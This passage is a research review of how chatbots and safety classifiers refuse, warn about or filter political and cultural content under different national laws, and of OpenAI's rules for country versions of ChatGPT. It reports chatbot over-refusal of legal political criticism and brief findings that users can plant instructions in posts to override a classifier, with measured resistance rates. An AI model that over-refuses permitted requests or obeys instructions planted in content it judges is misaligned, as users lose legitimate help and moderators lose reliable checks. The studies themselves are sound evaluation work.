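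The timing is weak evidence of a policy decision, since each topic had only about ten pages and a model can answer the same prompt differently from one day to the next. When Dai and colleagues tested a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times, although it had never refused the page in the regular audit. After retesting other pages too, they still concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. Few people ask a chatbot to recite encyclopedia pages, so the refusal rates don't show how often a model would answer a question on the same subject.

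### Warnings and reframing

Models can also treat a subject as sensitive while still answering. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested six models on 200 books that people had formally tried to remove from American schools or libraries, and 200 similar books that nobody had challenged. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus. They refused only 30 of 40,800 requests, or 0.07 percent. But they used warning language more often for the challenged books, with a difference of 8 to 15 percentage points depending on the model. The Chinese models were in the middle of that range.

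Some of these warnings may just be accurate answers. A program counted phrases such as "explicit" and "mature content", and the gap was largest for the prompt about why a book had been challenged. It is hard to explain a complaint about explicit content without using the word "explicit".

A quarter of the books on the list were challenged for LGBTQ+ themes, so all six models would probably have answered an ordinary English question about same-sex marriage. The study is a poor guide to how the Chinese models treat politics in China, because the list is American and only 10 percent of the challenges were about politics. A better test would use books that the Chinese authorities have banned.

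A low refusal rate can also hide a political slant. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Two older Chinese models, Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) and InternVL3-8B (2025), refused 9.0 and 11.1 percent of prompts. GLM-4.6V-Flash, from late 2025, refused 0.1 percent, less than any of the non-Chinese models. The paper argues that Chinese models increasingly answer and present the subject in the state's terms, so counting only refusals would make the newest model look the most open. But every model, including the non-Chinese ones, failed to convey the expected facts in 77 to 92 percent of its answers, so a missing fact alone does not indicate state influence.

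### Requests to criticise a government

Most of these tests used requests for information, but the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined requests to write criticism. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models, in English and from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the places that punish criticism and 14 percent of requests about the others.

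| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on 40 different requests, which the Board repeated five times. The report's separate breakdown for Taiwan shows some refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't fully consistent with these percentages. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.

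Whether a government was permissive or restrictive affected refusal rates only for requests to write criticism. The models refused nearly all requests for violent content, and they refused to give an opinion about a government 41 percent of the time for both types. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to say that the user should support a permissive government, but also more likely to advise against protesting against a restrictive one, often because of the danger. Some refusals to write criticism cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable and accepts that it can't identify the cause. But it is concerned about "censorship-by-proxy", in which Thailand's speech laws, for example, limit what a chatbot will write for a user in Australia.

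A more charitable explanation is that the models refused because of risks to people's safety. Handing out a flyer against the Saudi crown prince is far more dangerous than handing out one against King Charles, and many refusals mentioned risks to people. But this doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan well, because such criticism is legal and fairly safe there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, but only 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places. It may have learned to treat anything related to Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive.

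In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same requests, changing only whether the political activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. The gap also appeared among models with downloadable weights, but the experiments could not show whether the restrictions were in the weights or in the service that ran the model.

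A second experiment varied whether a request involved organising people and whether it supported or opposed the government. Organising affected the Chinese models' refusals more than the political side did, and they were more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. King, Pan and Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media in 2013, when censors tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. However, the models also refused some criticism that involved no organising.

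Most of the models in the Oversight Board's test also refused flyers more often than limericks, so Chinese models are not the only ones that are cautious about protest. Neither study tested language disputes, but if the pattern holds there, a Chinese model would be more likely to refuse to draft a call to rally for Tibetan-language schools than to refuse to answer a question about the schools.

### Where a refusal comes from

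A model may refuse because of patterns in its training data, because its developer trained it to refuse, or because a separate filter blocked the prompt or the answer. A company can change the data, the training or the filter in response to the law.

Noels and colleagues took error messages and identical stock replies as signs that a filter had blocked the answer, and varied wording as a sign that the model itself had refused. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while GigaChat, YandexGPT and occasionally Wenxiaoyan gave stock replies. The method is rough, because a model can also learn to repeat a stock sentence, and some of the varied "refusals" were statements that the model didn't know the person.

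Sending the same request by two routes is a better way to detect a filter. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this almost by accident while testing models on company reports. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own service and answered all 20 through an intermediary. The difference almost certainly comes from a filter on Moonshot's service. Eight of the questions concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so those refusals look like false positives.

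Running a model from downloaded weights also avoids the developer's filter, though the model keeps whatever it learned in training. This makes the DeepSeek figures hard to compare. Yadav and colleagues used a model that DeepSeek had released for download. The Oversight Board used DeepSeek's models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the optional filters there. The Board's results show what the models refused without DeepSeek's filter, and people using DeepSeek's app may well get more refusals.

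Researchers can isolate the effect of training data by training a model further on known documents and changing nothing else. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 2, using 6,400 items of Chinese state media. When they asked the model about Chinese politics in Chinese, nearly 80 percent of its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much state media has changed commercial models, because their training data is secret.

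Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of cases. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports figures for individual models ranging from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, in versions now about two years old or more. These figures measure tone rather than refusal, but they suggest that a model can absorb a government's views even if its developer never tried to follow that government's rules. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that was 91 percent accurate and found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested.

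Training data probably doesn't explain all of the Chinese models' refusals. Pan and Xu found that each model refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which wouldn't be expected if the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious about everything.

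The effect of law is the hardest to isolate. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's test, came out before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect, and the three that refused more came out afterwards. This timing fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown a cause. A stronger test would compare versions of one company's model from just before and just after November 2025, when China's standard with its refusal thresholds took effect. It would run both versions with and without the company's filter.

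## Safety classifiers: fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

A company with users in several countries has to decide whether one classifier or guard model can serve them all. Suppose it moderates 100 posts in three countries. All three countries allow 60 of the posts, and each of the other 40 is restricted in exactly one. The company must make 300 decisions, one for each post in each country.

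If the company shows every post everywhere, it makes 40 mistakes, all of them false negatives. If it blocks the 40 posts everywhere, it is right about each of them in one country and wrong in two, which makes 80 false positives. With one label per post, it can't do better than 40. In general, if $r_i$ out of $k$ countries restrict post $i$, the smallest possible number of mistakes is

$$\sum_i \min(r_i,\; k - r_i)$$

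With three countries, showing everything would cause 40 false negatives, and blocking the 40 posts everywhere would cause 80 false positives. A company may still prefer to block, because under the Gulf media laws the 80 false positives could cost it less than the 40 false negatives. With 27 countries, showing everything would still cause 40 mistakes, but blocking the posts everywhere would cause 1,040.

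To avoid both kinds of mistake, the system has to identify which country's rule applies. The company can give the classifier that rule with the post. Or it can have the classifier sort posts into descriptive categories, such as "insults a religion", and keep a table of what to do with each category in each country. The table is cheaper to run, but it only works if posts that any country's rules treat differently fall into different categories.

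### Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard

The categories in most guard models fit national rules on politics poorly. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, and *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces the list. The only one named for a political subject is elections, which covers false information about how voting works, such as the wrong date or polling place. The list has no category for blasphemy or separatism. Developers can rewrite it because it is part of the prompt, but Llama Guard did badly when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy.

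Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories for Alibaba's classifier, including violence, sexual content, "Unethical Acts" and "Politically Sensitive Topics". The last is much narrower than its name suggests. It covers deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, when the information is "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public or harm society.

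Read literally, this leaves out most of the four test items. A call for minority-language schools and a question about same-sex marriage aren't factual claims, so neither can be false. Criticism of a religion's founder would count only if it included a false claim about him, though it might be offensive enough to fall under "Unethical Acts". The disputed massacre fits best, but someone has to decide which account is untrue. By comparison, China's standard has eight risks under socialist core values, most of which don't depend on whether a statement is true.

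Qwen3Guard may have learned something broader than its written definition. Its developers tested it on PolST, an in-house Chinese test of politically sensitive material with 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 88.6 in its stricter setting, while Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8 and Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9. Llama Guard 3 scored 70.3 on a general safety test translated into Chinese, so language doesn't explain the gap. Presumably it was never trained to treat these political subjects as harmful. A program that flagged every PolST prompt would score about 76, so the low scores mean that the Llama Guard models let nearly everything through. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the user wants Chinese political rules.

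### Where "controversial" comes from

Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. The team defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or be "subject to disagreement across different applications". The way the team produced this label suggests that it marks something other than disagreement between countries.

The team started with about 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some by models. It labelled the ones that had no labels by combining votes from several of Alibaba's own models, with a small set of human labels as a reference. To find controversial examples, the team split the data into two halves. It trained a strict model and a loose model on one half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples for each. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two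 labels differed. The team repeated this with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to clean up the labels.

No step in this process compares annotators from different countries. The two models learned from the same pool of labels and differ mainly in how readily they call something unsafe. A rough way to picture this is that each post $x$ has a single risk score $s(x)$ and there are two thresholds:

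$$\text{controversial} \iff t_{\text{strict}} < s(x) \le t_{\text{loose}}$$

A company can count controversial posts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The choice greatly affects the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores on prompts.

| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (English) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAIMod (English) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| PolST (Chinese political prompts) | 88.6 | 72.3 |

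Aegis has stricter labels than OpenAIMod, so a different mode does better on each test. A company can change modes without retraining, which is an advantage over a model with only two labels. But the team's headline average of 90.0 on seven English tests uses the better mode's score on each test. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older model. A company entering a new country would have to choose a mode before it knew the results.

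A threshold also can't handle countries that object to different things. Suppose one country restricts a post mocking a prophet and allows a post mocking the army, while another does the opposite. If the post about the prophet has the higher score, any threshold low enough to catch the post about the army catches both, so no threshold can enforce the second country's rule. Separate settings for each category would help if the two posts fell into different categories, but both would probably fall under "Unethical Acts" or no category at all.

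The training data has a related problem. The team machine-translated its examples into 15 languages and checked the quality of the translations. It doesn't mention asking people who live where those languages are spoken to relabel the examples, so the translations almost certainly kept their original labels. A joke about a king that was labelled safe in English would also be labelled safe in Thai, although Thailand imprisons people for insulting the monarchy.

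Good translation doesn't solve this problem. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists prompts that received top marks for translation but may not mean the same thing to their new readers. One asks for jokes about someone from Turkey, and how offensive that is depends on the reader. Another asks for an American's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. A separate label for each language wouldn't be enough either, because countries share languages. *TWGuard* (2026) therefore uses Taiwan to examine whether guard models built for a language work equally well in its regional varieties.

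### Asking people in several countries

One remedy is to collect labels from people who live under the different rules. The D3CODE study, which used raters in 21 countries, showed how much regions can differ in rating the same English comment about religion or sexuality. Newer work in Southeast Asia shows that people within a country also disagree.

For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), native speakers from seven countries wrote or checked more than 21,000 prompts and answers. One part of the test starts from things people should not do in a given country. A model wrote content encouraging these acts, and four annotators judged whether each prompt and answer was safe, taking local tradition and regulation into account. The annotators disagreed more about this cultural material than about general safety topics. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family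 safe and others did not, even though Thai law, as the researchers describe it, punishes insulting the family but not criticizing it. When there was no clear majority, the researchers labeled the item "sensitive".

This middle label therefore reflects disagreement between people, unlike Qwen3Guard's. It still can't show that Thailand and Vietnam disagree, because the annotators who disagree are judging material about one country. Researchers would have to show the same post to annotators from different countries, as D3CODE did, to find disagreement between those countries.

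A written law reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) used a set of 1,000 German posts that two paid annotators had checked against Germany's law on incitement to hatred. The annotators, who had detailed guidelines but were not lawyers, disagreed about whether 132 of the posts were punishable, a large number given that only a small minority were.

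Guard models do poorly on the Southeast Asian material. Tasawong and colleagues measured how well 20-odd models and commercial services rank harmful items above safe ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Qwen3Guard scored 94.1 on general English prompts. On the prompts about things not to do, it scored 55.0 in English and 45.9 in Southeast Asian languages. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe, and the measure tends to fall when fewer items are harmful. But the three models they examined more closely also gave confident scores to sensitive items, even though people can disagree about them.

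Telling a model which country's norms to apply helped only when the model had been trained on text from the region. With that instruction, a version of Google's Gemma trained on Southeast Asian text improved by 7.3 points on prompts in local languages. Llama 3.3 got worse by 2.7 points and GPT-4o by 1.5. Naming a country in the prompt is therefore a weak substitute for giving the model that country's rule.

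The same team then trained its own guard models on examples about the region. In *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), models generated 870,000 examples per language, each written for a particular country and kind of person. On the cultural tests, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for ShieldGemma, a Google guard model.

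People labelled very little of this data, however. A language model rated each example ten times, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). Examples scoring from 0.33 to 0.66 were labelled "sensitive", so in the training data that label again reflects a model's uncertainty. When 32 native speakers checked 100 examples each, they rated about 8 percent as low quality. That is a decent result for generated data, but it doesn't show whether the borderline cases are the ones people in the region would disagree about.

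### A classifier that reads the rule

When a classifier takes its policy at run time, developers don't have to train a country's rule into the model. The best-documented classifier of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for download in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its inputs are a policy and the content to judge. It works through the policy in writing before giving a conclusion, and the developer decides what to do with that conclusion.

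OpenAI had developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To teach the model to apply any policy it receives, including one it has never seen, OpenAI gave it policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgements matched those of human experts. In the example above, a company would write a policy for each of the three countries and select one based on the user's location.

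Companies can also share policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) provides ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for this model. A regulator could publish its interpretation of a media law in the same form, so that companies would have to guess less about what the law means.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models had modest accuracy in an internal test where OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was correct 46.3 percent of the time and the smaller one 43.6 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 thinking, a much larger general model, and 52.2 percent for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.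 If there were five and mistakes on each were independent, a score of 46.3 percent would mean the model was right about each policy roughly 86 percent of the time. A company that puts several countries' rules into one prompt should expect at least one wrong answer fairly often.

On OpenAI's public moderation test, both sizes had an F1 score of 82.9. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 in loose mode without a custom policy. Reading a policy hardly helps on a test like this, where the rules are close to what most guard models learn anyway.

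The method also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of all computing in some of its launches, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and needs too much computing to run on everything a platform carries. TechInformed reports that the smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a small company can run it. The computing needed grows with the number of countries because the model must read each post separately for each policy, so checking a million posts against 50 national policies takes 50 million readings.

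OpenAI's solution is to use small, fast classifiers to select which content the reasoning model reads. If they passed on 2 percent of the posts, the 50 million readings would fall to one million. But the fast classifiers have to catch anything that any of the 50 countries might restrict. If they use a fixed list of harms like Llama Guard's, most of the political posts will never reach the reasoning model, which could apply the national rule.

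OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the model, and that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including policies nobody gave it. This matters in the EU, where a company that hides a post has to tell its author which law or rule the post broke, and might be tempted to copy the model's explanation.

People can also easily add instructions for the classifier to their posts, such as a line saying that the post is harmless. In a test of conflicting instructions in chat, which didn't involve moderation, the smaller model resisted a user's attempt to override its instructions only 51 percent of the time, and the larger one 73 percent.

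There is little evidence on how well these classifiers work in different languages. OpenAI tested general knowledge in 14 languages, and the larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 84.4 percent in French and 60.2 percent in Yoruba. The test put exam questions to a chatbot, so it shows only that the model understands some languages much better than others, not how well it applies a Nigerian law to a post in Yoruba.

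### Long policies with exceptions

National laws contain many exceptions, and gpt-oss-safeguard has a lot of trouble with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest level rewrites the rules with invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. The model has to name every rule the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and no others.

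| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Under this strict scoring, a model that judged single rules correctly 94 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 16 rules right only about 37 percent of the time. A company that only needs to know whether to block a post would see fewer errors. Even so, the fall from 38.6 to 2.0 percent is far too steep to result from the longer list alone.

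Most of the loss disappears when the model judges one rule at a time. The model then has to read each conversation about 29 times, and someone has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule. A lawyer could match exceptions to rules once for each statute. The model has difficulty with the invented concepts whether it judges the rules together or separately, so it may also struggle with laws that give ordinary words an unusual meaning.

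Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a statement the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or had denied, for the chatbot's own view. Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, which reported what experts had said, is the kind of answer that would cause this mistake. Models also often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to trigger it, and missed the context that ruled it out.

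Other models may do better with short policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes small guard models that read a list of rules written by the user. The policy goes in a trusted part of the prompt and the material to judge goes in an untrusted part, which should make hidden instructions less effective. The version with 4 billion parameters was right 89.3 percent of the time on one test and 71.8 percent on another, but it only had to decide whether there was a violation. According to Zhang and colleagues, some of the rules in the second test are instructions such as never using emojis.

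### German criminal law as the policy

Language models wrote the policies in SafePyramid, while two studies from 2026 used German law. Neither study tested gpt-oss-safeguard, but von Cossel tested gpt-oss-120b, the general model that OpenAI adapted into gpt-oss-safeguard.

Section 130(1) of the German criminal code punishes incitement to hatred. In simplified form, a post is illegal under its first paragraph if

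$$(\text{incites hatred} \lor \text{calls for violence}) \land \text{could disturb public peace} \land \text{protected target}$$

von Cossel compared three ways of giving this law to a model. The shortest prompt only names the offence. A long prompt adds the statute, definitions and instructions to check each element in turn. The third method, Rulemapping, asks the model a separate yes-or-no question about each element, and ordinary software combines the answers. The table shows precision and recall in percent on the 868 posts about which both annotators agreed.

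| Model | Name of the offence | Full legal guidance | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35 / 89 | 49 / 69 | 86 / 89 |
| GPT-4o | 37 / 91 | 34 / 99 | 83 / 84 |
| o1 | 34 / 100 | 36 / 100 | 80 / 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 / 100 | 37 / 93 | 48 / 91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34 / 95 | 37 / 94 | 75 / 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33 / 97 | 29 / 100 | 73 / 14 |

With either prompt, models caught nearly all the illegal posts, but more than half of what they flagged was legal. Adding the full legal guidance barely helped. Asking about each required element separately cut false positives sharply for most models. But with this method, one wrong "no" clears a post, and gpt-oss-120b missed half the illegal posts while GPT-5 mini missed most of them.

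The mistakes with Holocaust denial are the most relevant to national definitions. Most of the prompted models flagged such posts, sometimes for merely mentioning denial. Denial is a crime in Germany, but under a different subsection from the one in the prompt, so the models apparently used what they had learned elsewhere about hateful content or German law. In Germany, blocking these posts might be correct by accident. In a country that allows calm denial, a model that did the same would block legal posts even though its written policy didn't mention denial. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) had already found that models given hate speech laws often relied more on their earlier training than on the legal text.

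von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method, so an independent test would be welcome. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o's precision with separate questions was only 62 percent, though just nine of these posts were illegal. The work involved was modest: a legal researcher who didn't specialise in this offence needed seven or eight hours to build and refine the questions. A company would have to repeat that for every offence in every country, and keep the results up to date.

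Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested the German laws on insult and defamation with 3,263 tweets, of which about 13 percent were illegal. Their scheme has six yes-or-no steps. One step is to decide whether an opinion contributes to a topic of public interest, and if it does, the post is usually legal. Political content therefore makes a post more likely to be legal under these laws, so a classifier that has learned to treat politics as a risk would tend to mark legal posts as illegal.

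GPT-5.5's F1 score, averaged over the legal and illegal classes, was 0.440 when the prompt only named the offences. It was 0.716 with the six steps as separate questions and some labelled examples. The researchers changed both at once, so it isn't clear which helped more. Separate steps also worked best on average across the four smaller models they tested. But even in its best setup, each of these models missed between 26 and 57 percent of the illegal tweets, and Gnadt and colleagues recommend them only for selecting posts for human review.

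A small Gemma model trained on the labelled tweets scored 0.741, slightly better than the best result with examples selected for each tweet (0.733), which came from a much larger Gemma. The small model wrongly flagged fewer tweets but missed 57 percent of the illegal ones. A trained classifier is a reasonable choice where a country's law is stable and someone has labelled a few thousand posts, but a run-time policy makes more sense when the law has just changed or nobody has collected examples.

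Gnadt and colleagues' scheme has a limitation that no amount of legal text would fix. It treats tweets that make factual claims about someone as not punishable, because a court would have to hear evidence about whether the claims are true.

These two studies cover three or four offences in one country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is broader. Its "Legal Landmines" category includes insults to monarchs, blasphemy and rules on online speech in different countries. But it tests how chatbots respond to these subjects, so it can't show whether a classifier given the text of a country's law would apply it correctly.

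### Past cases instead of written rules

A company can also supply a country's definition as a collection of decided cases. In *Case as Judge*, the system turns each post into a structured description, finds the most similar past cases and combines their labels. Moderators can change the policy by relabeling cases or adjusting thresholds, without changing the model. A company could keep one library of cases and give each case a separate label for each country.

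Twitter's withheld tweets could fill such a library, but it would then reproduce the company's past enforcement, as the classifier trained on those tweets does. Similar wording is also a poor guide to legal similarity. When Gnadt and colleagues gave models the labelled tweets most similar to the one being judged, the models did barely better than with random ones. *Case as Judge* compares structured descriptions because raw examples can mislead in this way.

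Someone also has to choose the cases. For *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained what was wrong with each. GPT-4 then received the relevant explanations when it commented on a new post. Fifteen people from minority and majority communities rated the comments, and their usefulness ratings differed by ethnicity but not by religion. The group is far too small to settle much about Bangladesh, but all the raters were judging posts from one country, and anyone writing a single policy for Bangladesh would have had to choose between their views.

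## OpenAI's rules for adapting ChatGPT to national law

A company that gives its classifier a policy at run time can apply a different rule in each country. A chatbot's developer can adapt answers in much the same way. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out what can change in a country's version of ChatGPT and what has to stay the same everywhere.

The policy is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025 to build data centres with foreign governments and offer "customized ChatGPT to citizens". OpenAI argues that few countries can develop a leading model themselves, so most will have to adapt someone else's. In February 2026 it was piloting a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum, and exploring pilots in other countries.

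### What a country version can change

The policy depends on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec gives every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody can override a root rule during a conversation. System instructions come from OpenAI, developer instructions from companies that build on its models, and user instructions from the person using the model. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model can set one aside if the context suggests it should. The Spec's own rules on objectivity and lying are at user level, so they apply unless someone explicitly instructs the model otherwise.

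OpenAI applies some limits, which it calls red lines, to every deployment. It won't let anyone use its models for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, for manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It also commits to protecting people's privacy.

OpenAI makes further promises about products it supplies directly to consumers, including the standard version of ChatGPT. Users will have easy access to safety-critical information. Localisation can affect the language and tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify anything it has added.

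The promise about facts is hard to reconcile with the one about omissions, because leaving facts out usually changes their balance. OpenAI (2025) makes an explicit exception for this in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which bars localisation from overriding any principle above guideline level "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy doesn't repeat the exception, but a notice about legally required omissions would be pointless if the policy didn't allow them. The most sensible reading is that, when localising ChatGPT, OpenAI may leave facts out of an answer only if the law requires it and the user is told.

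A disputed massacre would test this reading. Suppose a country requires anyone who discusses the massacre to give the official death toll. ChatGPT could include that figure, identify it as an addition and put historians' estimates next to it. If the law also bans those estimates, ChatGPT could give only the official figure and a notice that something was left out, and the user wouldn't know how much higher the real figure was.

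The Spec also says "No topic is off limits", a rule OpenAI illustrates with a question about Tiananmen Square. A refusal breaks the rule, and so does an answer that describes the square's monuments but omits the events of 1989. But this rule is only a guideline, so the clause on localisation doesn't protect it. The rule against lying ranks higher and covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Together, the two rules would let a country's version of ChatGPT openly decline to discuss a subject, but not present a partial answer as complete.

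### A question about gay rights

Suppose a country bans promoting homosexuality but not discussing it, and a user there asks whether gay couples should be able to marry. For most moral questions, the Spec tells models to give context, including laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, without taking a side. An open answer would therefore describe the law in that country and elsewhere, and the main arguments for and against. The table compares this answer with three alternatives. The last column is an interpretation of the policy, not a ruling by OpenAI.

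| Answer | What the user sees | Does the policy permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | The law at home and abroad, with arguments on both sides | Yes, as long as national law allows all of it |
| Silent refusal | A statement that ChatGPT can't help, with no reason | No |
| Refusal with notice | A statement that a law prevents ChatGPT from answering | Only if the law covers the whole answer |
| Partial answer with notice | The legal facts, and a statement that some arguments are missing because of a law | Yes |

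The partial answer fits this law best, because a ban on promotion doesn't cover a list of countries that allow same-sex marriage. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes plans that are closer to a refusal with notice. He gives the example of a future ban on promoting LGBTQ+ content, under which users who asked about gay rights might get a message that their request violated the law. If the law banned only promotion, that message would be wrong, since asking a question isn't promotion, and it could frighten users into thinking they had committed an offence. If the refusal covered everything about homosexuality, a gay traveller also couldn't use ChatGPT to find out what the penalties were, which is arguably safety-critical information.

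A partial answer would be one-sided if the law banned only arguments in favour and ChatGPT removed only those. Removing the arguments against as well would restore the balance, but the law doesn't require this, so the notice would give a false reason for their removal. The policy doesn't resolve this problem. Removing both sets is probably the less bad option, provided that the notice states that OpenAI went further than the law required.

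A notice is also more useful when it is specific. A user who reads "arguments for same-sex marriage" knows what to look for elsewhere, but one who reads "sensitive content" learns almost nothing, even though both phrases name a type of information. In the UAE, OpenAI would have trouble even naming the rule, because the media law never mentions sexuality. The notice would have to cite something like "public morals", which is OpenAI's guess at what the law covers.

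Twitter's notices for withheld tweets worked similarly, but people in other countries could still read the tweets. A paragraph that ChatGPT leaves out may never have been written, so users may have nothing to look up. Still, OpenAI's promise probably gives users more than EU law does, since the DSA's duty to explain restrictions doesn't seem to cover a chatbot's refusals.

### Getting the notice into every answer

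A notice is easiest to produce when a separate filter removes the forbidden content. The model drafts a full answer, a classifier checks the draft against the national rule, and software removes the forbidden part and adds the notice. Producing a notice is much harder if the model has learned in training to avoid the subject, because its draft contains nothing to remove, so nothing triggers the notice.

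Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets by further training an existing model, since building a new one would cost too much. His example is teaching a model a local dialect, which doesn't require the model to leave anything out. He doesn't specify how OpenAI would enforce a speech law. If it also used training for that, it would need examples in which the model leaves something out and says so.

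OpenAI has promised the notice "in each model response", which is a demanding standard for a system that can answer the same question differently each time. If ChatGPT added a required notice correctly 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, the chance that a user with 20 affected answers would get at least one silent omission is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. The 98 percent is only an assumption, but models often fall short of their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

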